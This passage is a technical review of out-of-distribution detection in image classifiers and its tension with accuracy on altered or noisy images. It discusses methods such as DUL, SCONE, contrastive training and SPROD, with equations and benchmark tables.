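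The classifier also did badly on these images. Its accuracy was 76.18% on the ordinary images and 54.35% on the combined set, which implies about 35% on the altered ones. Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag such images. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would not call an altered picture of a dog unknown, and that flagging it may discard a correct answer. *COOkeD* (2025), a detection method that combines several models, follows the same convention. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that detectors should flag altered images because the network's output on them may be unreliable. Li and colleagues think developers have to choose between flagging altered images and classifying them well, since a classifier that becomes uncertain whenever appearance changes is not robust. On the ImageNet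 images, accepting every altered picture would leave about 65% of them with wrong labels, while rejecting them all would discard the 35% that the classifier gets right.

Some changes to training help with both tasks. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised accuracy on the combined set from 54.35% to 57.46%. With SHE, a score that compares an input's features with stored patterns from the known classes, it also raised full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best result in the benchmark. On the ordinary test, AugMix improved both accuracy and the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC by about 1.5 points.

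AugMix did not improve SHE's far-OOD result, which stayed at 83%. One possible reason is that far-OOD images also differ from known ones in appearance, as *COOkeD* points out, and a network that learns to ignore appearance cannot use that difference to detect them.

MOS, which sorts the classes into a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop between the ordinary and full-spectrum tests. Its near-OOD AUROC fell from 72.85% to 66.17%, which was worse than the softmax score on the ordinary test but better on the full-spectrum test.

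### The cost of training for uncertainty

A developer can often improve detection without retraining the classifier. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested methods that adjust a trained network's internal activations, and found that average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images hardly changed. Accuracy falls more when researchers train the network to be uncertain about outliers.

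*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines generalisation as accuracy on known classes after adding random (Gaussian) noise to the images. It compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with networks trained on outliers taken from a shrunken version of ImageNet. In this and the following studies, FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution images accepted as known at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

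| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, with the softmax score | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| Equal class probabilities on outliers | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| High energy on outliers | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| DUL (their method) | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |

Training for equal probabilities lowered accuracy by almost 15 points on noisy images but not on clean ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the loss. The size of the loss depends on the data. It was about seven points with a different set of outliers, and on ImageNet-200 no method lost more than 1.6 points.

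Zhang, Feng and colleagues explain the loss with a theorem about detectors that use the softmax score. Let $P_{\text{cov}}$ be the distribution of noisy known images and $P_{\text{sem}}$ that of images from unseen classes. The theorem gives a lower limit on the cross-entropy loss for noisy images:

$$R_{\text{cov}}(f) \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{sem}}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f) - \log K\bigr]^{1/2} - 2\,d(P_{\text{cov}}, P_{\text{sem}}) .$$

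$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the network's predictions. Its minimum is $\log K$, which it reaches when all $K$ classes get the same probability. As detection training lowers it to $\log K$, the middle term disappears and the lower bound on the loss rises to $C - 2d$. The constant $C$ depends on the two distributions and on the kind of network.

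The last term measures how differently networks can behave on the two kinds of image:

$$d(P,Q) = \sup_{f,f'}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\text{TV}(f,f')\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[\text{TV}(f,f')\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\text{TV}(f,f')$ is half the total difference between the class probabilities that two networks give to the same image. If $d$ is small, a network that is uncertain about unseen classes must also be uncertain about noisy known images.

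The argument therefore holds only if the network responds similarly to the two kinds of shift. Zhang, Feng and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that unseen images are extremely varied, and that some closely resemble known or noisy ones. That is true of the hardest cases, but $d$ compares whole distributions. If the networks are flexible enough for two of them to agree on every unseen image and disagree on every noisy one, $d$ reaches its maximum of 1, and the limit may then be uninformative.

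The theorem also bounds the loss, not the accuracy. With ten classes, a network that always assigns 11% probability to the right class and 9.9% to each of the others has a cross-entropy of 2.2, close to that of a random guess, but it labels every image correctly. The theorem makes uncertain predictions on noisy images plausible, but the evidence that they lead to wrong labels comes from the experiments.

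In those experiments, the conflict grew with the strength of the detection training. A very small weight on the energy term lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7%, while the error rate on noisy images stayed at about 9.5%. The largest weight lowered FPR95 to 6.1% but raised the error rate to 24.4%.

### Separating unfamiliarity from doubt about the label

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) tries to mark an outlier as unfamiliar without changing the class probabilities. The network outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, which define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities rather than a single set. The predicted probability of class $k$ is its average under this distribution, $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$.

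With two classes, the outputs $(90, 10)$ and $(9, 1)$ both give the first class a probability of 90%. The standard deviation around that value is three percentage points in the first case and nine in the second. A detector can use the larger spread as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, even though both outputs predict the same label.

DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it to minimise

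$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\max(0,\; h_0 + m - h)\bigr\rVert + \gamma\,\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_0)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second pushes $h$, the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution on an outlier, to at least $m$ above its value before fine-tuning, $h_0$; this entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. The third penalises any change from the original class probabilities $p_0$ to the new ones $p$.

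DUL kept the accuracy on noisy images and reduced FPR95 from 42.0% to 5.9%. Training for high energy reached a lower FPR95 of 3.6%, but its accuracy on noisy images was 79.0%. Adding the third term to this energy method raised that accuracy to 87.5% and FPR95 to 6.2%. Adding it to the method that trains for equal probabilities also restored accuracy, but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%. That method depends on changing the class probabilities on outliers, which the third term prevents.

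### Learning from unlabelled data in use

A system in use collects pictures that nobody has labelled, and these may include both altered known classes and unseen ones. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, train on such data, which they model as

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P + \pi_c\,P_{\text{cov}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{sem}} .$$

Generalisation again means accuracy on noisy images from known classes. In the main experiments, half of the unlabelled images are noisy CIFAR-10 images and a tenth come from unseen classes.

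An earlier method, WOODS, tries to reject as much of the unlabelled data as it can while still accepting 95% of the labelled known images. When the unlabelled data include noisy pictures of known classes, it learns to reject those too. It does this by lowering their logits for every class, which also leads to wrong labels. SCONE, the method of Bai and colleagues, adds a margin $\eta$, a negative number:

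$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}\{E(\tilde x_i) \le 0\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{E(x_j) \ge \eta\} \le 0.05 .$$

Here $E$ is the energy, $\tilde x_i$ are the unlabelled images, $x_j$ are the labelled ones, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts the images that meet the condition in braces. A further constraint limits the classifier's errors on labelled images. The detector starts to flag images at an energy of zero, and known images must now have an energy well below that. Noisy images whose embeddings lie close to those of known images should then also end up below zero.

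With house numbers as the unseen data, changing the margin gave these results:

| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy, noisy images | Accuracy, clean images | FPR95 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 95.00 | 3.19 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 |
| −50 | 84.56 | 94.83 | 19.24 |

Changing SCONE's margin from 0 to −10 raised accuracy on noisy images by 32 points, but the model also accepted five times as many images from unseen classes. An ordinary network using the energy score still did worse than SCONE at −10 on both tasks, with 75.05% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 35.59%.

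Another experiment shows that the conflict came from noisy images in the unlabelled data. Without them, WOODS reached 76.4% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 1.2%, so learning to reject house numbers did no harm. Its accuracy fell to 73.7% when a tenth of the unlabelled images were noisy, and to 52.8% when half were.

Bai and colleagues support the margin with a proof for two classes. Suppose every noisy image lies within a distance $\delta$ of a known image with the same label, and the difference between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A margin below $-\log 2 - L\delta/2$ then guarantees correct labels for all noisy images. However, the proof does not cover the detection of unseen classes. It assumes that the two logits are always opposites, such as 3 and −3, so the energy can never rise above $-\log 2$. A detector that flags only positive energies would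 therefore accept every input, including images of unseen classes.

### A contrastive version of the same idea

Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, use the same kind of unlabelled data and the same meaning of generalisation, but train with a contrastive loss. They describe the data as a graph in which each point is an altered view of an image. The strength of the link between two views $x$ and $x'$ is

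$$w_{xx'} = \eta_u\, w^{(u)}_{xx'} + \eta_l\, w^{(l)}_{xx'} .$$

The first part is large if both views are likely to come from the same image, as in SimCLR. The second is large if they are likely to come from labelled images of the same class, as in SupCon. Minimising their loss is equivalent to finding the matrix $F$ that minimises $\lVert \tilde A - FF^\top\rVert^2$, where $\tilde A$ contains the normalised link strengths and each row of $F$ is a rescaled embedding. Strongly linked views therefore get similar embeddings.

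This lets Wang and Li calculate the embeddings in a small example. The labelled images are sketches of angels and tigers, the unlabelled ones are paintings of angels and tigers, and pandas are the unseen class. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a random alteration links two images of the same class in different styles, and $\beta$ the chance that it links two classes in the same style. For one choice of weights ($\eta_u = 5$ and $\eta_l = 1$), there are two outcomes:

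- If $\tfrac{9}{8}\alpha > \beta$, a linear classifier trained on the sketches labels every painting correctly.
- If $\tfrac{9}{8}\alpha < \beta$, paintings of angels and tigers get identical embeddings, so no classifier can tell them apart.

The pandas have their own direction in the embedding in both cases. One embedding can therefore support both detection and generalisation, but how well it generalises depends on whether the alterations connect images across styles more readily than across classes. The pandas are an easy case because they share neither a class nor a style with the other images. A painted panda would have stronger links to the painted tigers.

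On CIFAR-10, Wang and Li detected unseen images by nearest-neighbour distance, while SCONE used the energy score:

| Unseen data | Noisy accuracy: SCONE | Noisy accuracy: Wang and Li | FPR95: SCONE | FPR95: Wang and Li |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House numbers | 84.69 | 86.62 | 10.86 | 0.13 |
| LSUN scenes | 84.58 | 85.88 | 10.23 | 1.76 |
| Textures | 85.56 | 81.40 | 37.15 | 12.05 |

The contrastive method detected out-of-distribution images better on all three sets in the table, but its accuracy on clean images was 1.1 to 1.6 points lower. Its FPR95 was 8.34 points lower on average over five sets. The three sets in the table account for all of that gain, so it must have been slightly worse on average on the other two. The results do not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because the training also differed: one method trained for 1,000 epochs from a random start and the other for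 100 epochs from a trained network.

Both studies train and test on the same type of noise and the same source of unseen images. They show what a system can learn from unlabelled pictures of its own surroundings, but provide less evidence about how it handles changes that were absent from training. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends the approach to shifts that develop over time, and also measures generalisation by performance on altered images of known classes.

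### Different layers for different tasks

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) use "generalisation" in another sense in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They freeze a trained network, fit a new classifier to its embeddings using labelled images of new classes, and measure that classifier's error. For example, a new classifier could be trained to name types of frog from the bird network's existing embeddings.

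They found that the more collapsed layers of a VGG17 network were better for detection and worse for learning new classes. This is plausible because collapse may remove the details that distinguish new classes. They concluded that a single set of embeddings cannot do both well, and designed a network with two parts.

The first part is an encoder trained to resist collapse. Its loss includes a term that pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

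$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \log \min_{i \ne n} \lVert z_n - z_i \rVert .$$

This term would be infinite if two embeddings coincided, so the images of a class can't all shrink to one point. The second part is a two-layer projector whose weights form a regular simplex and stay frozen during training. It encourages the class clusters to tighten before the final classifier. Detection uses the whole network, while generalising to new classes uses only the encoder.

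Harun and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100 and averaged the results over eight other datasets. Detection error is FPR95 with an energy score:

| Network | Embeddings | Detection error | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VGG17 | ordinary network | 94.92 | 49.54 |
| | encoder | 87.62 | 41.85 |
| | projector | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| ResNet18 | ordinary network | 97.40 | 49.42 |
| | encoder | 86.17 | 47.72 |
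| | projector | 69.70 | 63.08 |

Within each two-part network, the projector was clearly better for detection, and the encoder was clearly better for new classes. But even the projector accepted about two thirds of unseen images, so detection was still poor.

Collapse is only part of the explanation. The ordinary VGG17's embeddings were much more collapsed than the new encoder's by the main measure (0.77 against 2.18, where lower means more collapsed), yet their detection error was higher. Some changes also helped with both tasks. Batch normalisation rescales activations using the rest of the batch. Replacing it with a version that treats each image separately lowered the error on new classes from 52.0% to 41.9% and the detection error from 69.5% to 65.1%.

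The comparison also relies on a single detection score, the energy score, which can miss information that a nearest-neighbour distance would use. The encoder may therefore contain more information useful for detection than its 87.62% error suggests.

### Whether the conflict is inherent

A noisy picture of a gull and a picture of a frog have different correct answers, so the two tasks do not inherently conflict, except when a picture is so degraded that it could show either a known class or an unseen one. No detector can be right about both possibilities, just as no detector that processes one input at a time can fully separate two mixtures of the same groups.

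Most of the measured losses seem to come from the training objective. WOODS lost accuracy on noisy images when it was trained to reject them. The energy method recovered almost all of its loss when an added term kept the class probabilities from changing. Harun and colleagues' results suggest that detection and generalisation also conflict in a shared layer, but their results concern learning new classes, not labelling altered images of old ones.

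A small trade-off may remain even with a better objective, since DUL accepted slightly more unseen images than the strongest detectors did. The usual measures could also miss a larger trade-off, because SCONE, DUL and the method of Wang and Li are all judged by the classifier's accuracy on every noisy image, including any that the detector would flag. Suppose a classifier labels 88% of noisy images correctly, and the detector flags 40% of them regardless of whether the label is right. The system then labels only 53% correctly. In plots by Bai and colleagues and by Wang and Li, noisy images score close to clean ones, which is encouraging, but their main tables don't report how many noisy images the detector accepts.

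Whether SupCon can both detect and generalise depends on the kind of generalisation. Its training loss uses no outliers and does not reward uncertain predictions, so it avoids the cause of the 15-point drop. It also pulls altered views of an image together. If the alterations in training resemble those in use, this should help the classifier label changed images and help a distance-based detector accept them. Learning new classes is harder, because SupCon can discard much of the detail within broad classes, as it did in the earlier experiment with "animal" and "vehicle" as labels.

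SupCon already has an encoder and a projection head, but it may not suit the two-part design without changes. Sun and colleagues found that the encoder's output worked better than the head's for nearest-neighbour detection on ImageNet, while Harun and colleagues found the reverse with an energy score. The heads also differ, since SupCon trains its head and uses it to shorten the embedding to 128 numbers. A developer would need to test both layers with the intended score.

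### Detection and worst-group accuracy on one model

A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that report both detection and worst-group accuracy for the same model. Recent work on group robustness still measures only accuracy. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compares methods by worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds and two other image datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses the same two measures on six datasets, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* uses them on three.

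The closest method from the detection side is SPROD, by Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It works on the embeddings of an existing network and needs no group labels:

1. It computes one prototype per class, as the mean of the class's normalised embeddings.
2. It labels each training image by the nearest prototype. Within each class, it then makes separate prototypes for the images it labelled correctly and for those it mistook for each other class.
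3. It reassigns every image to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the means.

The nearest of the final prototypes gives a new image its label, and the distance to that prototype is the detection score.

An example with two coordinates shows why this could help with both tasks. Let the first coordinate be 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for no bird. Let the second be 1.5 for water and −1.5 for land. If 95% of each class has its usual background, the class means are $(1, 1.35)$ and $(-1, -1.35)$. A waterbird on land, at $(1, -1.5)$, is then closer to the landbird mean and gets the wrong label. SPROD gives these birds a prototype of their own, which changes the distances to the nearest prototype as follows:

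| Picture | One prototype per class | SPROD's prototypes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbird on land | 2.01 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1.01 | 1.00 |

With one prototype per class, the real bird looks more unusual than the empty lake. With SPROD's prototypes, the lake looks more unusual, and the bird also gets the correct label. Real embeddings overlap far more than in this example. The method also depends on the first step mislabelling the rare group, so if the background is too weak a cue to cause those errors, the rare birds stay in the main group.

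Zohrabi and colleagues report an average AUROC 4.7 points higher and an FPR95 9.3 points lower than the second-best method on datasets where unseen images share backgrounds with known ones, including Waterbirds and CelebA. These results are for detection, but the same prototypes are also used for classification, so measuring worst-group accuracy would take little extra work.
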